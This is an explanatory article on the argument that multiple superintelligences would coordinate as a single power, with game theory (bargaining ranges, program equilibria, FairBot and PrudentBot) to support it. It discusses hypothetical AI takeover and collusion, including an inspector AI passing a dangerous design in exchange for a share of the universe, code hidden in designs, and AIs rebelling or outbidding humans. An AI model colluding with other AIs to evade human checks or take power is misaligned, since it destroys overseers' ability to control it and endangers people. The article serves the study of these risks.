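# The argument that multiple superintelligences would coordinate and act as a single power

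## The claim and the hope it answers

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy. In the debate over whether humanity could survive the creation of such machines, some people hope that if several exist and none can dominate the rest, they will hold one another in check and leave humans safe. The argument that multiple superintelligences would coordinate and act as a single power is a reply to that hope. Its best-known defender is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Defenders expect superintelligences to read one another's code, bind themselves to agreements or combine into a joint successor, and so to treat humans much as one power would.

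The dispute is about misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with what their makers or humanity want. Such an AI need not be malicious. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which treats everything else, including people, as raw material or an obstacle.

In a unipolar outcome, one agent or one decision-making body holds decisive power. In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligences hold power and none can defeat all the others alone. The number of AIs does not by itself determine which outcome it is, because a hundred AIs that always acted on a joint decision would be a single decision-making body and would make the world unipolar.

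### Safety in numbers

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why they prefer a large population of superintelligences to a single dominant one. Suppose that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all its rivals, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population survives instead, it is nearly certain that about a tenth of them share those values, by the law of large numbers (the tendency of a proportion in a large sample to be close to the underlying chance). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a critical mass of aligned AIs could protect humanity even if most AIs were misaligned, and that humans might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international relations.

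Their judgment is tentative, and their main reservation concerns war. Superintelligences that fought one another for a long time without result could destroy humanity as a bystander. If such conflict were likely enough, they concede, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI. (Most of their paper concerns a different matter, a model of whether the first AI can attack before the next one can defend itself.)

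The thought experiment also assumes that each AI turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others. With twenty AIs, the chance that none is aligned is then 0.9 to the twentieth power, about 12 per cent. With fifty, it is about half of one per cent. But developers may all use much the same training methods, and if those methods fail, they may fail for every AI at once, leaving none aligned.

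Other versions of the hope rely less on aligned AIs and more on institutions. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a critical response to the book *Gaming the Future*, the book predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the United States constitution. Its publisher is the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI with human-level abilities across the board, but many writers in this debate also use it for superintelligences.) The scenarios in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* extend as far as a network of AI agents, humans and hybrids that cooperate through shared protocols, institutions and norms. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a single dominant AI with a fairly stable equilibrium of many AIs that partly compete and partly cooperate.

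Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked Yudkowsky on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a future in which strong AI is widely accessible, but a balance of power between AI systems, or between humans backed by AI, keeps the law in force and the world stable. This version of the hope requires less than Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's. The AIs need not care about humans, provided that they want a legal order and it happens to cover humans too.

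### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky told D'Angelo that superintelligences would form a natural coalition that excludes mammals. They could make "logical handshakes", agreements that hold because each side can verify how the other reasons, or jointly build systems they all trust. The balance of power among them would not include humans.

D'Angelo answered that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with one another far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said that they would not want to, because it would leave them worse off and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed about the lawyers, but said that building even one AI with values like that is the alignment problem. Without such an AI, the coalition has no reason of its own to protect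 people.

The two then argued over why an AI would want humans dead. Yudkowsky's reasons were that humans might build rival superintelligences, that very large-scale industry could boil the oceans for cooling, and that human bodies contain usable atoms. D'Angelo thought that stopping people from building rivals would be easier than killing them all, that preserving them would take few of such a powerful AI's resources, and that atoms were unlikely to run short. Yudkowsky granted that keeping humans alive in some form would take almost no resources. But he argued that an AI would have to place some value on humans to use even that much on them, and that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal that precise. By this stage they were disagreeing about whether the AIs would have any regard for humans, as D'Angelo assumed, and no longer about coordination.

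Yudkowsky's better-known statement of the argument is in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a numbered list of his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he claims that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He argues that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, an obvious equilibrium would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

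Point 35 targets the safety technique of having AIs check one another's work. Suppose one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, while the AI that inspects its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer wants to get a dangerous design approved but cannot work out what the inspector wants. It can still commit itself to sharing half the universe with any agent that inspects its designs and lets them pass. If the inspector can verify that commitment by examining how the designer reasons, it can rely on the promise and approve the design. Human-level minds cannot verify the commitment this way, so nobody can offer them the same bargain. For readers who doubt that reasoning alone can bind an agent, Yudkowsky adds a cruder version in which the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence, which the inspector can see will divide the universe between them.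 He concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent".

Yudkowsky himself says "probably", and the qualifier is warranted because he gives no derivation for either point. A deal between two AIs that split everything evenly is about the easiest case, and he does not explain how twenty AIs of unequal strength would choose among the many possible divisions.

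Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the entry *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they call it a hard question whether there will be several superintelligences of similar ability, since one AI might win first. If there are several, the AIs might build one successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. If they stay separate and set up property rights, those rights need not extend to humans. The AIs could inspect one another's minds for honesty. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both sides trust. A human supervising such a project could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

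In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the ten per cent case, or one very close to it. They write that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good and built many, the good ones could strike a deal on humanity's behalf that might win it a tenth of the universe. But they think that developers are nowhere near hitting such a narrow target ten per cent of the time, and that a thousand AIs with a thousand slightly different strange goals are no better than one.

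That concession changes what the argument is about. If a tenth of the AIs are aligned, then superintelligences' ability to make and keep agreements helps humans, because it prevents the endless war that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein fear and lets a friendly minority negotiate protection that it could never win by force. The same ability is deadly if no AI in the bargain cares about people. So a reader can accept everything Yudkowsky says about coordination and still find the multipolar outcome safer, as long as the chance of alignment is not negligible and alignment does not fail in all the AIs at once.

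### Where the idea came from

The argument later drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a note published in a journal in 2006, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The definition is deliberately broad and includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and can contain many agents with goals of their own. It could even arise without a conqueror, if all advanced cultures came to share the same values, or if a moral code spread whose followers favored one another, eventually giving everyone else reason to join.

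Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he did not consider that bad in itself, since a singleton could stop arms races. But he also gave an argument for keeping many separate powers. When one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, intervene in it or take in its emigrants, but a bad singleton has no neighbours that could do so.

Bostrom's note gave no reason why AIs in particular would form a singleton by consent. Dai (2008) offered one in *trade or merge?*, posted to SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligence. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily to get the most out of cooperation. Yudkowsky's later version adds humans to the scenario but excludes them from the AIs' cooperation.

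### Utility, efficiency and the prisoner's dilemma

Three ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, recur in everything that follows.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an ideally rational agent maximises the expected value of that number. Suppose an AI assigns 10 to controlling a whole galaxy, 6 to controlling half of it and 0 to controlling none. A war that gives it an even chance of winning the whole galaxy or ending up with none is worth 5 to it (half of 10 plus half of 0), so it prefers a peaceful half share at 6. The numbers have to reflect the agent's attitude to risk as well as its order of preference. If this AI assigned only 4 to the half share, it would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but it would prefer to fight.

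An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose two AIs are dividing a hundred galaxies, and each wants as many as possible. A split of fifty each is efficient, and so is ninety for one and ten for the other. A war that destroys twenty galaxies and leaves each side with forty is not efficient, because both would have done better with fifty. An efficient division can still be unfair, and it can give humans nothing.

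The prisoner's dilemma shows how rational agents can fail to reach an efficient outcome that they all want. Each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, though both would have preferred 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. A promise to cooperate does not help by itself, because each player would still gain by breaking it.

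The legal scholar Peter Salib uses this game to describe relations between humans and AIs. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2025), he explained that under current law each side may do best to disempower the other as decisively as it can, because it expects the other to do the same, although both would be better off if they left each other alone. The hope that AIs will check one another assumes that they will be stuck in a similar trap, too distrustful to combine. Yudkowsky replies that superintelligences, unlike humans, can escape the trap because they can see inside one another.

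### The argument in six premises

Neither "AGI Ruin" nor the supplement sets the reasoning out step by step. A fair reconstruction has six premises.

1. The superintelligences pursue long-range goals, which resources and security help them to achieve.
2. They gain by agreeing: each expects more from some available agreement than from conflict or from going it alone.
3. They can settle the terms, choosing one agreement from the many that would benefit them all.
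4. They can make the terms binding, so that each has good reason to expect the others to comply.
5. The agreement leaves humans out. Humans cannot earn a place in it by anything they offer or threaten, and no AI with enough weight in the bargain spends that weight on them.
6. For humans, the result is as bad as rule by one hostile power.

Agreeing on terms and making them binding are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, only one outcome is worth agreeing on, so the only difficulty is trust, and being able to read the other agent's code seems to solve it completely. But if two AIs have a hundred galaxies to divide, there are many efficient splits, and each AI prefers a different one. Even if they trusted each other perfectly, they could still fail to agree on who gets what.

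Alignment matters to premise 5, in the clause about AIs that might use their influence to help humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's friendly tenth contradicts only that clause. Their analogy with small states challenges the other half of the premise, since a small state usually has something to offer a coalition, such as a port, a vote or soldiers. Whether humans would have anything comparable to offer is a separate question from whether any AIs are friendly to them.

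An argument with six premises is also weaker than it seems on a first reading. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, should give all six together only about 26 per cent. Defenders can fairly answer that 80 per cent is too low for the third and fourth premises, because each could come true in several independent ways. Critics who assign these probabilities must at least say which premise they doubt.

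### Truce, alliance and merger

"Acting as a single power" can mean three things, and writers on both sides slide between them.

| Form | What the AIs do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Truce | They refrain from fighting one another | Premises 1 to 4, for terms that cover only the AIs' dealings with each other |
| Alliance against humans | They keep their separate goals but follow a common policy towards humans, and share what they take | Premises 1 to 5, for terms that also cover what humans hold |
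| One merged agent | A single successor replaces them and pursues an agreed combination of their goals | Premises 1 to 4 in their strongest form, and premise 5 if the successor is to threaten humans |

A truce is the least demanding form of coordination and does not by itself threaten anyone. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for four decades while each went on protecting its allies from the other. Superintelligences at peace might protect groups of humans in the same way, and people would not be caught in a war between them. Arguments that rational agents avoid destructive wars support a truce, but it takes a further argument to show that superintelligences would form a coalition against humanity.

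Merger requires much more. The AIs must permanently fix how much each one's goals will count, and each must satisfy itself about the successor before giving up its separate existence. Critics often attack this claim because it is so strong, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on it. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, which explains why the AI takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It* has a single culprit, they write that it makes little difference whether one AI or a collection carries out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense. In the entry on the rule of law, they use "one AI" loosely, for any amount of powerful machinery that does not seriously compete with itself.

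They are right that an alliance is enough. In a multipolar outcome, humans are protected from a hostile AI because the other AIs might intervene. If the others agree to stand aside in return for a share, that protection is gone. The AIs don't have to like each other, have similar goals or stay on good terms afterwards. European states had divided most of Africa between them by 1914, and they went to war with one another that same year, but the war did not give Africans their independence. Not every AI has to join, as long as those that do can overpower the other AIs and the humans combined.

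Effective unipolarity is a nominally multipolar outcome in which the AIs act towards humans as one power would. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* describes how the AIs' dealings with one another might fit the ideal of voluntary cooperation under checks and balances, while to humans the same AIs would look like an unchecked government.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the point at which AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Two of the four kinds he distinguishes bear on whether having many AIs protects people. An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. A set of AIs has a coordination advantage if they would succeed by acting together and are able to do so. People can prevent the unilateral kind by keeping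 the rest of the world strong enough relative to each single AI, which a multipolar outcome does if the other AIs would resist. Carlsmith considers the coordination kind harder to avoid.

Both sides of this dispute usually grant one of the two conditions in his definition, that many superintelligences together could overpower humanity. They disagree about the other, whether the AIs would be able to act together, which premises 3 and 4 address. Even AIs that could take over together might not choose to. Each would gain less from a shared takeover than from one it carried out alone, and a partner might inform on it, so it may do better to keep working within human institutions. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that restraint to fail once the AIs are strong enough to seize whatever reward humans were offering to informers. Eric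 Drexler, who has long argued for building AI as many separate services, replies that the people who train and arrange the AIs can make such collusion hard to start.

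## What AIs with different goals gain by agreeing

Premise 2 of the argument for coordination is that the AIs gain by agreeing, and defenders hold that this is true even when their goals conflict. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an AI that wants to turn it into staples cannot both get their way. But defenders cite a result from the study of war, that fighting uses up part of what the two sides are fighting over, so they have more to share if they settle. If the AIs gained nothing by agreeing, the argument would fail at this premise, and it would hardly matter whether they could trust each other.

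### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when both sides know that war brings losses. In his model, A and B dispute a prize of size 1. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses c_A and B loses c_B from the fighting itself. In the simplest case, each side's utility is linear, so half the prize is worth half as much as all of it. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

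A prefers to settle if x > p − c_A. B prefers to settle if 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently x < p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any split between p − c_A and p + c_B to war, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, can either split resources worth 1 or go to war for all of them. A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. War is therefore worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, or 0.8 in total. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. If A gets 0.6, for instance, each side ends up 0.1 better off than it would expect to be after fighting.

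The range of deals both AIs would accept is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, whatever the odds of winning. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9 but does not shrink. A weaker AI gets a worse deal, but there is still a deal that suits both.

In the example, both sides expect to gain from war, one by 0.5 and the other by 0.3, but some settlements are better than war for both. Fearon was arguing mainly against the common view that war breaks out when each side expects more benefit than cost from it, which leaves out the comparison with a settlement.

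The derivation doesn't depend on why A and B want the prize, so it also applies when one AI wants to make paperclips and the other wants to make staples. It may even fit AIs better than states. Fearon set aside wars that leaders start because they get the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, and an AI that fights for itself would suffer its own losses.

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. The first is that there is one true probability that A wins, and that both sides know this, even if private information leads them to estimate it differently. The second is that neither side prefers gambling for the whole prize to a guaranteed share equal to what the gamble would win on average. The third is that the prize is divisible. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle leave no room for a settlement, but he doubted that this often happens, because the sides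 can pay each other, link the dispute to other issues, or draw lots. He noted that Mafia dons apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to divide construction contracts among families. Powell (2006) went further and argued that there are settlements both sides would prefer to fighting even when the prize is indivisible.

A lottery works because it can give each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. If A gets the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B gets it otherwise, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, just like a 60–40 split. The loser still has to honour the result, but that is a problem of enforcement and does not show that the two had nothing to gain.

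It is less certain that the gain is large than that it exists. The model measures the costs of war relative to the prize. For superintelligences the prize might be a galaxy, and a war that ruined the Earth could use up a negligible part of it. If war costs each side only 0.001, the range runs from 0.599 to 0.601, and a slight disagreement about the odds could hide it. Clifton makes the related point in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict costly by human standards might not be costly by the AIs' own.

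The larger loss from war may come from the risk that nobody wins. If a war had a 10 per cent chance of leaving both sides with nothing, that alone would reduce A's expected payoff by 0.06 and B's by 0.04 in the running example, and the range would run from 0.54 to 0.64. So for AIs with linear utility, the strength of premise 2 depends heavily on whether both could lose.

### Unrelated goals and opposed goals

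Drexler's readers argued in 2022 over whether AIs with different goals gain by agreeing, after he published his case that people can prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. One commenter held that two AIs that want to remake the universe in different ways are in a zero-sum contest, where whatever one gains the other loses. The commenter reasoned that almost any long-range goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, so the two would want the same resources. They might ally out of necessity for a time, but sooner or later one would be able to overpower the other with little loss to itself, and would do so. The commenter likewise expected that Germany and Japan would eventually have fought each other had they won the Second World War.

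Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, answered that unrelated goals are not necessarily opposed. If humans might shut both AIs down, each AI would rather get rid of the humans and let a coin toss decide which AI gets the universe than have both be shut down. In a zero-sum contest, the AIs would be indifferent between those two outcomes.

The table gives the first AI's payoff and then the second's.

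| Outcome | Unrelated goals | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI gets everything | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| The second AI gets everything | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| A fair coin decides who gets everything | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Humans shut both down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A paperclip maximiser gets no paperclips if a staple maximiser wins, and none if humans shut both AIs down. These outcomes are equally bad for it, so it can only gain from the coin toss. If its rival instead wanted as few paperclips as possible, each AI would consider the other's victory worse than a joint shutdown, and the coin toss would be worth no more to them than being shut down.

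The first commenter accepted the arithmetic but rejected the last row, arguing that a real conflict between AIs will almost certainly have a winner and that the resources burned in fighting over the Earth are trivial compared with those of the galaxy. Without the last row, the payoffs for unrelated goals always add up to 1, so the contest is effectively zero-sum. The disagreement is therefore over two factual questions, whether both AIs can lose (or waste much of the prize) and whether they are bound to fight later. For AIs with linear utility and unrelated goals, the possible answers combine as follows.

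| | They can avoid a later fight | They are certain to fight later |
|---|---|---|
| **Both can lose, or fighting is wasteful** | A lasting settlement benefits both | A temporary alliance can still benefit both |
| **One always wins and nothing goes to waste** | Neither can gain except at the other's expense | Neither can gain except at the other's expense |

The top right corner matters most for humans. Suppose that two equally strong AIs are sure to escape human control if they cooperate, but that if they don't, there is an even chance that humans shut both down. Suppose also that, once free, they are certain to fight each other at a cost of 0.1 each. Each then expects 0.4 from cooperating and only 0.2 from refusing. They gain by allying although both know that the alliance will end in war. The commenter could be entirely right that such alliances are temporary, and humans would still lose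 everything before it mattered. (A certain later fight does rule out a permanent truce, and if the balance of power is shifting, the AI that is losing ground may prefer to fight early.)

The same commenter also made a better argument. If humans still have some power, the contest has three sides, and an AI could just as well ally with humans against the other AI. This is right as far as the payoffs go, since nothing in them favors an alliance between the two AIs over one with humans. Defenders of the coordination argument therefore need some further reason why humans would be left out.

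Two AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to offer one another, so developers might try to create such a pair on purpose. Yudkowsky granted that two AIs with exactly opposite utility functions might betray each other, but thought that building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than present training methods allow. The commenter replied that inverting a utility function is easy, since one AI only has to minimise what the other maximises. That works for a goal written as a formula, but developers train modern AIs and do not write their goals down that way, so they have no formula to invert. The opposition would also have to be exact. If the paperclip minimiser cared even slightly about staples, it could accept a few more paperclips in return for a great many staples, and both AIs would be better off.

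Differences between goals can increase the gain from a deal. Suppose one AI is impatient and puts 0.8 of its value on nearby galaxies and 0.2 on distant ones, while another has the reverse preference. Splitting every region equally would give each AI 0.5. If the first takes the nearby galaxies and the second the distant ones, each gets 0.8. Two AIs that both wanted the nearby galaxies could not both gain from such a trade.

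### Linear, risk-averse and spiteful goals

So far, every AI has valued half the prize half as much as the whole. Other utility functions give different ranges, even when A still has a 0.6 chance of winning and fighting still reduces utility by 0.1.

| What a share of the prize is worth to each AI | Splits that both prefer to war (A's share) |
|---|---|
| The share itself (linear returns) | 0.50 to 0.70 |
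| The square root of the share (diminishing returns) | 0.25 to 0.91 |
| The square of the share (increasing returns) | None |

With diminishing returns, the first part of the prize is worth the most. War is still worth 0.5 to A, but a guaranteed quarter of the prize is now worth as much, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. B would accept any share above 0.09. Fearon pointed out that there are divisions both sides prefer to war even if war costs nothing, since each side would give up part of its expected share to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. Without war costs, A's share in such a deal could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84.

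With increasing returns, A would demand at least 0.71 of the prize and B at least 0.55, which add up to more than the whole. Fearon compared leaders with such preferences to compulsive gamblers and doubted that many had existed. But even A and B could agree to a lottery for the whole prize, and both would prefer it to war if A's chance of winning were between 0.5 and 0.7.

An AI with linear returns will accept a guaranteed share only if that share is at least as large as what it expects to win, on average, by gambling. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this to people who want to offer a misaligned AI a share in return for not rebelling. If the AI thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, they must offer it more than half the universe.

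Forethought proposes training AIs to have sharply diminishing returns in resources. Its running example is the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so this AI values a few hundred dollars nearly as much as the universe. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and a human promise to pay it has a 51 per cent chance of being kept. An offer of x dollars is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds the 0.5 it expects from rebelling once x passes 100 times the natural logarithm of 51, or about $393. Forethought puts the necessary offer at about $394, or some ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. An AI with a ten-thousandth of this risk aversion would want about $3.94 million, which is still very little to pay for a superintelligence's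 cooperation.

This AI cares about its chance of being paid at all. If it thought there was only a 49 per cent chance that humans would pay, no offer could stop it rebelling. Forethought accepts that an AI almost certain of victory would rebel no matter what anyone promised it, and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs.

Risk aversion also makes alliances between AIs more attractive. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of seizing everything alone and a 95 per cent chance with a partner that would take half. If the AI has linear returns, the joint attempt is worth 0.475 to it, slightly less than the 0.5 it expects alone, so it does better without the partner. Forethought's risk-averse AI values half the universe almost as much as all of it, so the joint attempt is worth about 0.95 to it.

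But the same AI would settle with humans for about $390 if it were 97 per cent sure that they would pay. Forethought also considers a misaligned AI that tries to outbid the humans. If the risk-averse AI thinks the humans are 51 per cent likely to pay $394 and the rival is at most 50 per cent likely to keep its word, it will choose the $394 even if the rival offers the whole universe. Forethought expects humans to be the more credible bidders, because they can build a public record of paying, while an offer from another AI might be a test. Yudkowsky, however, expects superintelligences to be able to verify one another's promises. If he is right, other AIs could be the more credible bidders, and risk aversion would draw the AIs together.

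Nobody knows what kind of utility function a superintelligence would have, or whether it would have one at all. Forethought reports that, in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. That is encouraging for Forethought's proposal, but nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, and an AI might behave differently when given a real opportunity.

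Spite is the hardest case for premise 2. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful AI minds a war's destruction less because its rival suffers too, and it values victory more because its rival gets less.

Spite narrows the bargaining range for AIs with otherwise linear goals. In the running example, A expects to hold 0.5 after a war and B expects to hold 0.3, so without spite both prefer a split to war if A's share is between 0.50 and 0.70. If each AI subtracts half of the other's holdings from its own when it values an outcome, that range shrinks to about 0.57–0.63. If each subtracts all of the other's holdings, the contest is zero-sum and no split is better than war for both. With any more spite than that, at least one of them would prefer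 war whatever the split.

If only A is spiteful, A benefits. When A subtracts all of B's holdings and B subtracts nothing, the range runs from 0.60 to 0.70, so A can hold out for more than before.

 

Macé and colleagues suggest that training might select for spite because other agents give way to one that seems willing to bear heavy losses. Spite might also arise if developers keep whichever AI scores highest relative to its competitors, because harming a competitor then helps an AI as much as improving does. They propose selecting AIs on absolute performance instead, but they are not confident that anyone could reduce spite in an AI whose alignment had already failed.

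Spite between AIs would be poor protection for humans. A spiteful AI might enjoy harming people as well as its rivals, and spite could stop friendly AIs from joining forces against hostile ones.

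## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Two AIs that would both gain from an agreement may be unable to trust each other to keep it. The prisoner's dilemma models this problem. The payoffs here are again 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Premise 4 of the argument for coordination is that superintelligences can make their agreements binding. The most developed case for this premise comes from open-source game theory, which studies players that are computer programs and can read each other's code before they act.

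### The program that cooperates with its own copy

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program takes the other's code as input and outputs its player's action. The game is played only once, so the players have no reputation to protect and no later round in which to retaliate. But one player's choice of program can change what the other player's program does.

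*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program that compares its own text with that of the other player's program, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

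This works only if the programs' texts match exactly. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an irrelevant comment in the code, or writing one copy in C++ and the other in Python, is enough to make such a program defect against an otherwise equivalent one. Superintelligences from different developers would not have matching texts by accident. They could agree on a text beforehand, or each could carry a list of acceptable programs, but then they would have to do all their reasoning about whom to trust before the game began.

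### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if there is none. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs as statements about numbers.

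No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as the axioms prove nothing false, because then no proof exists that a defecting opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that CooperateBot will do so. It finds no such proof for DefectBot, which always defects, so it defects.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, the two programs cooperate. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both should fail to find a proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and every one of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

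The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. A system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, even though the conditional looks like a harmless expression of trust in proofs.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. A proof of P would give each FairBot a proof that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and P would be true. The formal system can establish this from the text of the two programs, so it proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it then also proves P. Each FairBot finds that proof in its search and cooperates.

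The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then both FairBots cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for writing such sentences.

1. Suppose that S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining this with S itself, it can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If it can prove that both FairBots cooperate, each finds a proof and does cooperate. So if S is provable, both FairBots cooperate.
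3. That conclusion is S. The first two steps therefore amount to a proof of S.
4. Since S is provable, both FairBots cooperate, by step 2.

Neither program has to cooperate on trust, because neither waits for the other to act. The two programs also don't need identical code. Barasz and colleagues showed that FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that rely on different axioms.

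It matters that FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. A program with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, sounds more trusting. But two copies of it defect against each other, by the same reasoning with "defect" in place of "cooperate". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with machine-checked proofs. It also solves the open problem of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs. FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, so the other program gets the worst payoff in the game. Two agents that can read each other's code perfectly may therefore still defect if they follow the wrong rule.

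### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 3, although it could safely defect and earn 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with everyone.

PrudentBot's second test needs slightly stronger axioms than its first. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that FairBot won't find a proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel showed Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore adds this assumption as an axiom for its second test.

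The table gives the payoff of the program on the left and then that of its opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something that puts its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing a wider outbreak, but it almost never does. Nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by infecting friends. The example is less comforting if people are in the virus's position. Someone who cannot read code cannot tell PrudentBot from DefectBot and must treat them alike, and if that person cooperates with both, PrudentBot defects.

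No program, including PrudentBot, is best in general, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet." They considered the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and warned that the computations might take impossibly long.

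### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot may search through proofs of any length, which no physical computer can do. Critch limited it to proofs of at most k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. The result also covers a wide class of programs that Critch calls fair. Roughly, these programs cooperate whenever they find a proof that their opponent will cooperate, within a limit that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate if their limits are high enough, however differently their designers wrote them.

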